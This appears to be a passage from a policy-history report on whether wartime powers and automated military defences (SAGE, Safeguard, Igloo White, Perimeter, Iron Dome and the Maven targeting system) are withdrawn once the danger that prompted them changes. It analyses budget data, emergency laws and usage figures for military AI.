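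Part of the difference went to households. In the same data, a ten-point cut in defence spending coincided with a rise of about one point in transfers such as pensions and veterans' benefits, and the rise was larger when the economy was booming. This second result is less secure because, once Granese and colleagues separated booms from slumps, it held only if they left out the early 1930s. It therefore rests mostly on what happened after the Second World War. If it is right, the United States kept the taxes but cut much of its defence spending, and those cuts made room for the new benefits.

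In *What goes up, must come down?*, Cappella Zielinski, Fordham and Schilde (2017) tested whether military budgets fall when threats shrink as well as rise when they grow. They expected budgets to rise more readily than they fall, because armed forces have good reason to ask for more when a threat grows and to play down the possible savings when it shrinks. Using data from many countries since the Second World War, they found no evidence that changes in threat were linked to changes in military spending in the short run, and little evidence of a link in the long run, although countries facing greater threats did spend more than others. Recessions cut budgets more reliably than reductions in threat did. An army might therefore lose a system it still needs because tax revenue has collapsed, or keep one it doesn't need because public finances are healthy.

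### The American demobilisation after 1945

According to an essay in American Heritage, the American government shrinks between wars, "but never back to its pre-war level". Defence spending is a good test of this because it is the part of government most directly tied to the threat. The shares below are rounded from the federal government's historical budget tables.

| Fiscal year | Defence spending, share of GDP | Situation |
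|---|---|---|
| 1940 | under 2% | Before the US entered the war |
| 1945 | about 37% | Peak of the Second World War |
| 1948 | about 3.5% | Three years after victory |
| 1950 | about 5% | Eve of the Korean War |
| 1953 | about 14% | Peak of the Korean War |
| 1956 | about 10% | Three years after the Korean armistice |
| 2000 | about 3% | A decade after the Cold War |

(The national accounts measure defence differently and give a higher wartime peak. Granese and colleagues, who use them, put 1944 at 43%.)

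The essay is right in the narrow sense that the 1948 share was about twice that of 1940, but by then about 95% of the wartime rise had been reversed. The armed forces had shrunk from roughly 12 million people to under 1.5 million. Something similar happened after the First World War. According to an article from FEE, a free-market foundation with no reason to favour the government, the draft ended with the armistice in November 1918 and most of the economic controls had gone by the end of 1920.

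After the Korean War, by contrast, most of the increase in defence spending remained. Spending rose by about nine percentage points of GDP between 1950 and 1953, and three years after the armistice it had fallen by only four.

The Second World War was far larger than the Korean War but left much less extra military spending behind. The threat that remained after each war explains this better than a simple ratchet, in which war itself keeps spending higher. Germany and Japan had surrendered and lost their arsenals in 1945, but in 1953 North Korea had only stopped fighting, and the Soviet Union, which had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, was still arming. American officials had called for a large military build-up in April 1950, two months before the Korean War began. The lasting rise came with the next threat, and by the test proposed earlier, an army that keeps its defences up while it faces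 such a threat is not locked in. When the Soviet Union collapsed, military spending's share of the economy fell again, to about 3%. That figure overstates the retreat, because the economy had grown so much that 3% of it in 2000 bought far more than 3.5% had in 1948.

Most of what the United States gave up in 1945 was people, and they wanted to leave. Soldiers in Manila demonstrated in January 1946 because the army was sending them home too slowly, and their families wrote to Congress. Families will not put the same pressure on Congress to withdraw a targeting platform.

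Work on the newest wartime technology, however, continued after the war. In January 1947 the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb, passed to a new civilian agency. That year Congress also created the Central Intelligence Agency, which took over part of the work of a wartime spy service. Neither change shows up as a large increase in the budget. Similarly, according to an encyclopedia entry at Econlib, the Social Security Act of 1935 gave the state a new role two decades before it had a major effect on federal spending. AI software costs little compared with ships and soldiers, so a defence ministry could shrink dramatically after a war and still keep all of its AI.

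In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, a post for the Independent Institute, Higgs argued that statistical series miss the legacies that matter most, which lie in institutions and ideas. On that view, the 1948 figure does not refute him. His example is Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War, and the younger officials around him, who shaped American foreign and defence policy for decades afterwards. When the next threat came, the country had people who knew how to run a large mobilisation and a tax system able to pay for one. In terms of Dixit's model, the war had lowered the cost of entry. This argument is plausible but hard to disprove, because if data series cannot show such an influence, they cannot rule it out either.

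### Powers with an expiry date

President Truman declared a national emergency in December 1950, after China entered the Korean War. The declaration was still in force in the early 1970s, and presidents had used powers under it during the Vietnam War. A Senate committee found that it was one of four emergencies that nobody had ended, the earliest dating from the bank failures of 1933. The committee also found that some 470 provisions of federal law gave the president extra powers in an emergency.

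Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The act ended most of the powers that presidents held under the old declarations, effective two years after it passed. It made every new emergency expire after one year unless the president renewed it, and it required Congress to consider every six months whether to end each one.

Emergencies proved very easy to renew. President Carter declared one in November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents were still renewing the emergency more than forty years later. The stated reason is that the two countries are still carrying out the agreements that freed the hostages, so inertia may not be the whole explanation. Congress largely ignored its duty to consider every six months whether to end each emergency. At first it could end one by a vote that the president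 could not veto, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a law, which the president can veto, as President Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end his emergency at the Mexican border. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023 with a law that President Biden signed, about a month before he planned to end the emergency himself.

The surveillance powers that followed the attacks of September 2001 had a stricter kind of expiry date, since they would lapse unless Congress itself acted. Hanke and Higgs (2001), in *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet*, warned that November that laws and agencies created in a crisis often become permanent. Congress had been worried enough about this when it passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October to set an end date of 31 December 2005 for sixteen of the act's surveillance provisions.

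In 2006 Congress made fourteen of the Patriot Act's sixteen expiring provisions permanent and gave the other two new expiry dates. One of those two was section 215, which let investigators demand business records and other "tangible things" with an order from a secret court. The National Security Agency used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and Congress renewed the section more than once while the public knew nothing of the programme. Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, revealed it in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, later could not find a terrorism investigation whose outcome the programme had changed.

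The next expiry date, in June 2015, gave the critics leverage. Supporters of section 215 needed a new law to keep it in force, and they had to accept an end to bulk collection to get one. Expiry dates gave Congress regular chances to reconsider, but there is little reason to think that the 2015 renewal would have differed from the earlier ones if an outsider had not leaked stolen documents.

Section 215 lapsed in March 2020. Both houses had passed versions of a renewal, but President Trump, still angry about the surveillance of a former adviser to his 2016 campaign, threatened a veto, and the House abandoned its vote. No one had decided that the terrorist threat was over. Even after the lapse, investigators could still use the power in cases they had already opened and for offences committed before the deadline, and a narrower records law from 1998 came back into force. The NSA had already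 shut down what remained of its phone-records programme in 2019, after repeated technical and legal problems.

The most useful lesson for wartime AI authority is that an expiry date matters more when the legislature has to pass a new law to renew a power. The date then gives opponents leverage, although most of the PATRIOT Act powers still became permanent. If a president or a defence minister can renew the power alone, the date is close to a formality.

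Letting legal authority lapse may be harder for automated air defence than for surveillance. When section 215 lapsed, the FBI could fall back on older kinds of court order that its agents knew how to use. If a legislature lets the authority for an automated air defence system lapse, it may find that no crew can take over, and it will then renew the authority whatever it thinks of the system. An expiry date ends permission to use the system but does not make it easier to stop using it. It would work better if the army also had to show in an exercise, at each renewal, that it can still operate the defences manually.

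### Methods that come home

Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall, two economists who build on Higgs, argue in *Tyranny Comes Home* (2018) that wartime powers used against people abroad can also come to be used at home. They call this the boomerang effect. A government fighting abroad faces weaker legal limits than it does at home, so it can experiment with ways of controlling people. People who become skilled at this later return and take jobs that use those skills. The agencies they join adopt their methods, and the equipment gets cheaper as the state buys more of it.

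One of their cases, which draws on the work of the historian Alfred McCoy, is that of Ralph Van Deman, an army officer. After the United States took the Philippines from Spain, its army fought a long war against Filipino nationalists, and Van Deman helped run an intelligence office in Manila that kept card files on local leaders. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, he persuaded the War Department to set up a military intelligence section and became its head. The section watched American civilians it suspected of disloyalty, with help from a large volunteer organisation, the American Protective League. After Van Deman retired, he kept private files on suspected radicals until his death in 1952.

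The case documents a person and a method moving from a colony to the home country, but it is harder to show that the method would not have appeared otherwise. American employers had hired private detectives to spy on unions since the nineteenth century, and several city police forces already kept watch on anarchists. Other countries at war in 1917, including some whose intelligence chiefs had never served in a colony, also spied on their own citizens. Coyne and Hall also choose cases in which something did come home. A fair test would count how many of the methods used abroad came home, and would include those that did not, such as the camps into which the army forced Filipino villagers.

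The boomerang effect may matter more for software than for card files, since a border agency can install a targeting platform without hiring the officers who used it in the war. But the domestic surveillance of 1917 shrank after the armistice. The army cut its intelligence staff, and in 1924 Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone told the Bureau of Investigation, the future FBI, to stop investigating people's political opinions. The bureau's political work expanded again from 1936, when President Roosevelt, worried about fascists and communists, asked its director, J. Edgar Hoover, to investigate them.

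## What became of earlier automated defences when the danger changed?

Tax records and surveillance laws are only indirect evidence about weapons. Armed forces have run automated defences since the 1950s, so we can also look at what happened to five of them: SAGE, the American computer network that directed fighters against bombers; Safeguard, an American missile defence; Igloo White, a belt of electronic sensors in Laos; Perimeter, a Soviet system for ordering nuclear retaliation; and Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets over Israel. The danger simply faded in hardly any of these cases. More often, it outgrew the defence, or the owner left the war.

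### SAGE

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. MIT Lincoln Laboratory recounts that American officials found out the next month, when a weather aircraft returned to Alaska with radioactive dust on filter papers. According to *The Birth of SAGE*, a study by the air force's Air Defense Command, the Berlin blockade and the Korean War added to the alarm, and by the end of 1950 the government had approved a network of 75 radar stations.

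People still plotted the bombers' progress by hand. Winkler (1997), in *Searching the Skies*, a history for the US Air Force, describes airmen on scaffolds marking it in grease pencil on the back of an enormous Plexiglas board, working from telephone and teletype reports. The air force claimed its defences could stop 30% of an attack, but a committee under the physicist George Valley thought 10% more likely.

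SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) replaced the boards with computers that weighed 250 tons and held some 49,000 vacuum tubes. Radars sent data straight to the computer, which combined it into a single picture and tracked each aircraft. Operators chose the targets and weapons, and the computer helped guide the fighters. Development and deployment cost $8 billion in the first ten years. *The SAGE Story*, by MITRE, the non-profit company that took over the engineering in 1958, puts the cost above that of the Manhattan Project.

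The first SAGE centre opened in June 1958, ten months after the Soviet Union had successfully launched an intercontinental missile. SAGE could not defend against missiles, and its concrete blockhouses could not survive a nearby nuclear explosion, so a missile strike could have destroyed the network before the first bomber arrived. Even so, new centres kept opening until December 1961.

The United States then cut SAGE quickly. In December 1962 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recommended closing six centres and seventeen radar stations, and President Kennedy agreed. The centre at Minot, North Dakota, which had started work in June 1961, closed in May 1963, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By 1970, six of the 22 centres that had directed fighters at SAGE's peak were left, but those six ran until 1983, still using their vacuum tubes.

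Part of the explanation is that Soviet bombers still existed and could have attacked unopposed if the country had no air defence. Someone also had to identify stray aircraft in peacetime. In October 1971 a Cuban aircraft crossed the coast unnoticed and landed in New Orleans. After a Louisiana congressman took up the matter, the air force reopened a radar network along the Gulf of Mexico.

This explains why the United States kept watching its skies. It kept using computers from the 1950s to do so because their replacement was repeatedly delayed. An air force study had recommended in 1963 that newer control centres and radar aircraft replace SAGE between 1966 and 1975. Harold Brown, the air force secretary, proposed another modernisation plan in 1966. McNamara approved it and promptly carried out the parts that saved money, but he postponed the parts that cost money because the Vietnam War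 was absorbing the budget. The Pentagon and the civil aviation authority then spent the 1970s negotiating over shared radars. By the end, Winkler reports, the air force often had to buy vacuum tubes from Eastern bloc countries, which were allied with the Soviet Union. The computers that replaced each half-acre machine were the size of a vending machine, and the new centres saved millions of dollars.

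In terms of Dixit's model, the ministry accepted high running costs because leaving the system required an upfront payment. That may have been sensible in the 1960s, since the radar aircraft were not ready. By the late 1970s, when computers had become far cheaper, keeping the system looks more like lock-in. The lock-in was to the machine rather than to air surveillance, which the United States would have wanted in some form even if changing systems had cost nothing.

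SAGE is also a rare example of a force going back to manual work. Before SAGE, radar stations directed fighters themselves and had nearly 200 people each, which SAGE cut to just over 100. In 1961 McNamara, worried that missiles would knock out the SAGE centres, asked for a manual back-up. It was working by December 1962, with 27 radar stations as control centres and 28 more in support. Setting it up mostly meant restoring the posts that SAGE had abolished, and the change was easy because the old method had been out of use for less than five years. The air force later automated the back-up too, and had mothballed nearly all of it by the mid-1970s, while the older SAGE centres kept running.

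SAGE's methods also spread to other command systems. Most of the nearly two dozen that the air force began in the late 1950s descended from SAGE in some way, according to *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019). In its 2020 budget, the U.S. Air Force still requested money for a fixed control system that combines radar data into one picture of the country's airspace. This work has continued for almost seventy years, although the computers used in 1958 are gone.

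### Safeguard

Safeguard was much shorter-lived. Its forerunner, Sentinel, was a thin defence of American cities against the few missiles China might one day have. People who lived near the proposed sites objected to the nuclear-armed interceptors, and in March 1969 President Nixon replaced the plan with Safeguard, which would begin by protecting Minuteman missile silos from a Soviet attack. The Senate split 50–50 over Safeguard that August, and the vice-president's casting vote saved it.

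Opponents of the Safeguard missile defence system feared they would never get another chance to stop it. Adam Yarmolinsky, a former Pentagon official, warned that production would create powerful pressure for more. Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, used papers from Nixon's archives to explain why the programme declined instead.

The army's system in North Dakota had a long-range radar to detect incoming warheads and a second radar to track them and guide the interceptors. Thirty Spartan missiles were meant to intercept the warheads in space, and seventy Sprints the rest inside the atmosphere. Both types carried nuclear warheads, so people had to authorise their use, but the tracking and guidance happened too fast for anyone to do by hand. The system cost nearly $6 billion, or $21.5 billion in 1996 prices, according to Schwartz (1997) in *Missile Defense*.

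The Safeguard site became fully operational on 28 September 1975 according to Lang (2017), an article by an army historian in *SMDC History*, or on 1 October according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977). The House of Representatives voted to shut the site on 2 October, and the Senate followed in November. The mission formally ended on 10 February 1976. Including a period of limited operation from April 1975, Safeguard defended the United States for about ten months.

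The decision followed years of doubt about Safeguard. In 1970 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, passed on an army estimate that the first two sites would save only about 20 of the country's 1,000 Minuteman missiles from an all-out attack. Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the White House that Safeguard would meet its specifications but contribute very little. One weakness was that each site had only one tracking radar, because the designers had planned for a small Chinese attack. A Soviet warhead that destroyed the radar would leave the silos undefended. In 1973 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told the army to plan for reduced operations, and the next year he told Congress that Safeguard would run at full capacity for only a year.

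Safeguard met its specifications, and Lang records that it was on schedule and reliable to the end. Test results like these can mislead anyone judging whether a defence is worth keeping, because they measure it against the attack its designers had in mind rather than the one the enemy could launch.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, as amended by a 1974 protocol, limited each side to a single site, ending the remaining hope that Safeguard's North Dakota site would be the first of many. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was fitting its missiles with several warheads each, and the House Appropriations Committee concluded that Safeguard would soon be almost useless for protecting Minuteman.

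Spinardi sets this history against Arthur's theory of lock-in. Large government projects often involve short production runs, so they gain less from growing adoption than commercial products do. They tend to survive because of commitments, especially contracts or international agreements that are painful to break. William Walker found that such commitments explained why Britain kept reprocessing nuclear fuel for so long. Safeguard had none of them, and the one relevant international agreement worked against it. The army was already promoting a different design for defending silos, and Bell had made clear that it wanted no more missile-defence contracts. About a third of the population of Langdon, a small town near the site, had work connected with the project. People in the area had the most to lose, but they could not save it.

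Safeguard was also easy to close because the United States had never stopped relying on the deterrent it had before the system existed. Throughout, it threatened to retaliate against a Soviet attack with missiles, bombers and submarines. Closing the site therefore required no substitute and no retraining, however much the country had spent on building it.

Safeguard is good evidence that a government can abandon a defence system despite a huge investment. But the Soviet threat to Minuteman was growing at the time, so the case is poor evidence that governments disarm when danger recedes. In the earlier example of the battery, protection was worth less as the threat fell, but a missile defence that a large attack would overwhelm can be more useful against a small one. The United States next approved a national missile defence in 2002, against countries such as North Korea. Spinardi thinks the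 smaller threat did more than better technology to make the idea attractive again.

Even Safeguard survived in part. Congress let its long-range radar keep operating, and the air force took it over to warn of missile attacks.

### Igloo White

In 1966 American scientists proposed a barrier of sensors to stop North Vietnam from moving troops and supplies into the South. American forces never completed the part across Vietnam, a fortified line, but the part in Laos, Igloo White, ran from January 1968 to February 1973.

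Aircraft scattered microphones and vibration sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the road network the North Vietnamese used. The sensors radioed their signals to an aircraft overhead, which passed them to a computer centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. When successive sensors detected a convoy, the computers could estimate its speed and predict where it would be in a few minutes. Staff then sent aircraft to bomb that stretch of road. In *The Closed World* (1996), a history of Cold War computing, Paul Edwards puts the system's cost at nearly $1 billion a year.

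Nobody could easily check the results, because they lay under jungle in a country where the United States was officially not at war. Senate staff reported in 1971 that the air force's count of trucks it believed it had destroyed the previous year was larger than the number the American embassy thought existed in all of North Vietnam. The North Vietnamese had also learned to fool the sensors, for example with recordings of truck engines. In the spring of 1972 they invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery, much of which must have got past the sensors.

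Igloo White ended because the United States left the war. The Paris agreement of January 1973 took the remaining American troops out of Vietnam, and a ceasefire in Laos followed in February. Traffic on the trail then increased, and the North captured Saigon in 1975. The danger the system was meant to counter had not passed, but it now fell on the South Vietnamese, who had no such system. An army fighting abroad can stop depending on such a system by going home, as American forces did, but that option isn't open to a country defending its own cities.

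The technology remained in use after the war. In the early 1970s the US Border Patrol began to place sensors of the kind developed for Vietnam along the border with Mexico, as Iván Chaar López recounts in *The Cybernetic Border* (2024). This fits the boomerang effect that Coyne and Hall describe, in which methods used in war abroad are later used at home. But from 1976 American civilians also used such sensors in the Sinai desert, to watch two mountain passes and reassure Egypt and Israel that neither was preparing an attack. The same equipment could serve a bombing campaign, a border force and a peace agreement, so its survival alone is weak evidence that a wartime purpose has survived.

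### Perimeter

By the early 1980s, Soviet planners feared that an American strike could kill their leaders before anyone ordered retaliation. Missiles launched from submarines, or from West Germany after Pershing IIs arrived there in late 1983, might hit within minutes. Perimeter was meant to get the order to retaliate through even after such a strike.

The fullest public account of Perimeter is David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which relies heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command systems. On this account, the leadership would activate Perimeter during a crisis and give advance permission to launch. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the leaders broke off, the decision would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit firing orders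 to the remaining nuclear missiles. Perimeter began regular duty in 1985.

Other people in a position to know gave different accounts. In the early 1990s an American contractor, BDM, interviewed former Soviet officials for the Pentagon. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general of the missile forces, described a system that could fire automatically once someone had switched it on. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said that engineers had worked out an automatic version but the military leadership had rejected it. These accounts may refer to different designs, or to the same one at different times. Historians have no published budget and few documents, so they rely mostly on the memories of a few men. The claim that officers were present in the bunker, which would make the system semi-automatic rather than fully automatic, depends on that testimony.

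Yarynich defended Perimeter, arguing that it made a mistaken launch less likely. A Soviet leader who saw an uncertain radar warning would otherwise have had only minutes to choose between firing and perhaps losing the ability to fire. With Perimeter switched on he could wait, since retaliation would follow even if he died. This benefit depended on the leader trusting a machine whose own errors could have been catastrophic, and no one has shown that any Soviet leader used it this way.

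Russian officials say Perimeter stayed in service after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, when the fear of a surprise American attack should have fallen sharply. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the missile forces, told a newspaper in 2011 that it was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, said in 2018 that it still worked and that Russia had improved it. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the "dead hand", Perimeter's nickname, during a public quarrel with President Trump.

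None of this evidence is independent. Russia benefits if others believe it will always be able to retaliate, whether or not the rockets still work. But if the officials are telling the truth, Perimeter comes closest of the five systems to having lasted through a real fall in danger. It would have been easy to keep, because it probably cost little compared with the missiles it commanded, and few people in Russia knew enough about it to object. The American arsenal also still existed, so a Russian general could argue in 1995 that the lull was temporary.

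### Iron Dome

Israel approved the development of Iron Dome after its war with Hezbollah in 2006, when about 4,000 rockets landed in the north of the country. Palestinian groups were also firing rockets from Gaza. The first battery entered service in March 2011 and shot down its first rocket in April.

A radar detects the launch, and a computer predicts where the rocket will land. The battery lets the rocket fall if it is heading for open ground, but fires an interceptor, supervised by its crew, if it is heading for a town or a base. An interceptor costs an estimated $40,000 to $100,000, many times the price of a simple rocket, and the United States has contributed billions of dollars to the programme.

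Israel reported that about 1,500 rockets were fired from Gaza in November 2012 and that Iron Dome intercepted 421, with a success rate of about 85%. For the 2014 war, the figures were about 4,500 rockets, 735 interceptions and 90%. These rates count only the rockets that the batteries tried to intercept, though people often read the 90% as covering every rocket fired. Interceptions were about 28% of all rockets fired in 2012 and 16% in 2014. These lower shares are not a fault in the system, because a rocket that will land in a field doesn't need to be intercepted.

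Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, disputed even the narrower claim. He argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2014 that an interceptor has to meet a rocket almost head-on to have a good chance of destroying its warhead. Most of the smoke trails in the photographs and videos he studied showed interceptors approaching from the side or behind. He put the success rate at perhaps 5%, and credited Israel's sirens and shelters with keeping deaths low. His critics answered that amateur videos capture only some engagements and that he had no access to the interceptor's design. Michael Armstrong, who studies military operations mathematically, used casualties and property damage to estimate that Iron Dome stopped less than a third of the threatening rockets in 2012 and between 59% and 75% in 2014.

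Armstrong's method is more convincing because it measures harm on the ground, although it can't fully separate the effect of interceptors from that of shelters. The military has better data but hasn't released enough of it for outsiders to settle the argument. Even with an interception rate of 60%, Iron Dome would still be hard to give up.

Israel has never had a long enough peace to test whether it would do so. Ceasefires have been temporary, rockets have increased in number and range, and Israel now also faces drones and Iranian ballistic missiles. It has responded by adding batteries and other layers of defence, including a laser meant to shoot down rockets much more cheaply.

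Some critics think Iron Dome has helped to prolong the threat. Yoav Fromer, an Israeli historian, argued in the *Washington Post* in 2014 that the system made rocket fire bearable and so let Israelis put off dealing with the underlying conflict. Amir Peretz, who had approved the project as defence minister, told the same newspaper that it was a stopgap and that only diplomacy would bring lasting quiet. The critics' argument looked stronger after 7 October 2023, when Hamas fired thousands of rockets while its fighters broke through the barrier around Gaza. If the critics are right, the system stays valuable because its success gives Israelis one less reason to seek an end to the attacks.

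One argument for Iron Dome is that a government has time to think when its citizens are not dying. Israel invaded Gaza in the winter of 2008–09, before it had the system. In 2012, with Iron Dome in place, it called up tens of thousands of reservists but accepted a ceasefire after eight days without invading. But it invaded again in the next war, in 2014, largely to destroy tunnels that interceptors could not reach.

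The critics also assume that unprotected voters would have pressed for a settlement. *Terrorism and Voting* (Getmansky and Zeitzoff, 2014) tested something close to this by comparing Israeli towns as they came within range of rockets from Gaza between 2001 and 2009. The right-wing vote was two to six percentage points higher in towns within range. Right-wing parties were less willing to make territorial concessions, so rocket fire seems to have made voters less likely to support a compromise. This weakens the claim that fear would have produced a settlement without Iron Dome. The system may still have made leaders, rather than voters, less willing to take risks for peace.

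### Why some ended and others stayed

Neither the money already spent on a system nor its age explains much about whether it was kept. Safeguard cost billions and closed at once, while Perimeter was probably cheap and may still be running. SAGE lasted a quarter of a century, even though its owners could barely replace its parts.

Whether these systems lasted depended less on contracts or jobs than on functional dependence, which is how much the owner still needed what the system did. After closing Safeguard, the United States relied on retaliation as before. After Igloo White ended, American forces went home. If Israel switched off Iron Dome during an attack, people in Sderot and Ashkelon would be in more danger within the hour, and nothing else could protect their homes from short-range rockets on the same scale. SAGE was in between, because the United States could do without most of the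 centres but still needed some air surveillance.

The two systems that ended had also performed badly, or seemed likely to. They may have closed because they were easy to give up or because they were not worth keeping, and these cases don't show which. A better test would be a system that worked, faced a threat that clearly fell, and had no ready substitute. Perimeter might qualify if anyone could verify its history. Another American system meets part of the test. The air force accepted two huge over-the-horizon radars from the manufacturer in 1990, and by March 1991, with the Soviet threat shrinking, planners recommended scrapping both. Winkler reports that the air force compromised by running the eastern radar part-time and keeping the western one in storage. It could do this because it had managed without either radar until 1990.

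These five cases cannot show how often automated defences outlast the danger, because they are all famous and were chosen partly for their different endings. Historians write books about systems that cost billions or might have ended the world, but seldom about a battery that an army sold for scrap. The two closures among the five are therefore not evidence that automated defences have a 40% chance of being withdrawn.

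| System | Threat that prompted it | What it automated | Cost | What happened when the danger changed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Soviet bombers | Plotting aircraft and guiding fighters | About $8 billion in ten years | Missiles overtook bombers. The US cut it to six centres by 1970 and replaced those in 1983, but kept the task | The country still needed air surveillance, and replacements came late |
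| Safeguard | Soviet and Chinese missiles | Tracking warheads and guiding interceptors | Nearly $6 billion | Soviet missiles outgrew it. Congress closed it in 1976 and kept one radar | It offered little protection, and retaliation remained in place |
| Igloo White | Supplies and troops moving through Laos | Finding convoys and predicting their position | Nearly $1 billion a year | The traffic continued, but the system stopped in 1973. Others reused the sensors | American forces left the war |
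| Perimeter | A strike that killed the Soviet leaders | Part of the process of ordering retaliation | Unknown | The Cold War ended. Russian officials say the system is still on duty | Uncertain; the American arsenal remained |
| Iron Dome | Rockets from Lebanon and Gaza | Predicting impact points and guiding interceptors | Billions of dollars, much of it American | The threat grew, and Israel expanded the system | Towns would lose protection immediately |

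## How far did the wars in Iran and Ukraine deepen reliance on AI?

The wars that spread Maven and Ukraine's AI-guided drones are still going on, so nobody can yet observe whether armies will give these systems up. Most older automated defences, by contrast, have a full or nearly full history. We can already ask how fast the use of Maven and the drones grew, how much of that growth amounts to dependence, and what governments did during the fighting that will make the systems harder to drop later.

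### How Maven turns sensor data into a strike

The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system that grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to search drone video for possible targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public description of the system. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

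Maven first collects data from sources that can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in images, search the pictures and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst checks the label, and Maven puts the object on a map that also shows friendly forces and civilian populations.

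The user then selects a target. Maven ranks the aircraft or other units that could strike it, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. After choosing one, the user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result on video.

Language models became part of this process in late 2024. They let staff ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), a commander can ask for a list of radar stations or missile batteries ranked by importance. After an attack, the system can read the damage reports and draw up a new list within minutes.

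Officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike, but the value of that review depends on the data behind it. On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. US officials told the *New York Times* that an investigation had found the United States responsible. According to a preliminary American assessment, intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. Officials blamed human error, and it is unclear whether AI played any part. Either way, an analyst checking the target against those maps would have found nothing wrong.

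The best public evidence that the US military needs Maven comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. CSIS quotes an assessment that about 20 people in the targeting cell of the army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. If that is right, a corps that lost Maven mid-campaign would need nearly 2,000 more trained people to return to the old method, which would be a serious functional dependence. But the comparison doesn't show how well the 20 would do with simpler software, and an exercise is easier than a war in which the enemy learns to fool the sensors, as the North Vietnamese did in Laos.

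### What the wartime figures measure

Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has put the total at 2,000 after 96 hours and 13,000 after 38 days. Klare reports that on 8 April the White House also put the total at more than 13,000.

By these numbers, after a much faster first day, the forces struck about 330 targets a day for the rest of the first four days and about 320 a day from then on. The first day's targets probably came from lists that planners had prepared before the war, so that day's total is a poor measure of how quickly Maven finds new targets. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That can hardly refer to hitting targets from a prepared list, since the American-led coalition fired about 500 cruise missiles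 at Iraq in roughly a day in March 2003. Measuring dependence would require an estimate of how many targets the same aircraft and missiles would have hit in 2026 with the older software, and nobody has published one.

Another much-quoted figure, 20 billion tokens a day, was a peak, not an average. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson said daily use reached that level at one point in the campaign. The spokesperson also said peak daily use had risen by 4,425%, which implies an earlier peak of about 440 million tokens.

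Ordinary use seems to be far below the peak. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At 250 words a page, that is 1.5 billion words, or roughly 2 billion tokens, a tenth of the peak. Broader measures of use also grew much less than the peak did, rising from one month to the next by 89% on classified networks and 38% on unclassified ones. A few automated programs that each read thousands of reports can multiply the number of tokens without many more people relying on the system.

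Maven's user counts come from different dates, which seems to explain why they differ. The figure of 20,000 that some reports gave in spring 2026 dates from May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that about 50,000 people had used Maven in January and more than 100,000 now did. Between January and September, Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that there were over 50,000 users.

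| Date of the count | Maven users | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 | Earlier reports, cited by CSIS |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | Mazol, quoted by Harper |
| Spring 2026 | Roughly 80,000 | An estimate by CSIS |
| May 2026 | Over 50,000 | Testimony by Stanley |
| September 2026 | Over 100,000 | Mazol, quoted by Harper |

CSIS reached 80,000 by assuming that the number of users had kept doubling every six months, as Palantir claims it had for more than two years. Stanley's lower figure may have been out of date. If it was current, most of the new users joined after the 38-day air war ended in early April.

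The war may not have sped up Maven's growth. The number of users rose from 20,000 in May 2025 to 50,000 in January 2026, doubling about every six months. Over the next eight months it doubled once, to "over 100,000". Unless the actual figure is much higher than 100,000, Maven grew slightly more slowly in percentage terms during the war than before it, although more people joined.

Use of AI in the Pentagon is also less widespread than the totals suggest. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that about 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million staff, or 43%, used commercial AI tools in June. Maven's 100,000 users are less than 3% of the staff. Stanley testified that the Pentagon's general AI portal had over 1.2 million users, but only about 30,000 people had received training through it. Staff use AI largely for office work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's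 chief technology officer, said that AI can draft a report to Congress in 5 hours instead of 200. Losing that tool would slow officials down, but it would not leave a city without air defence.

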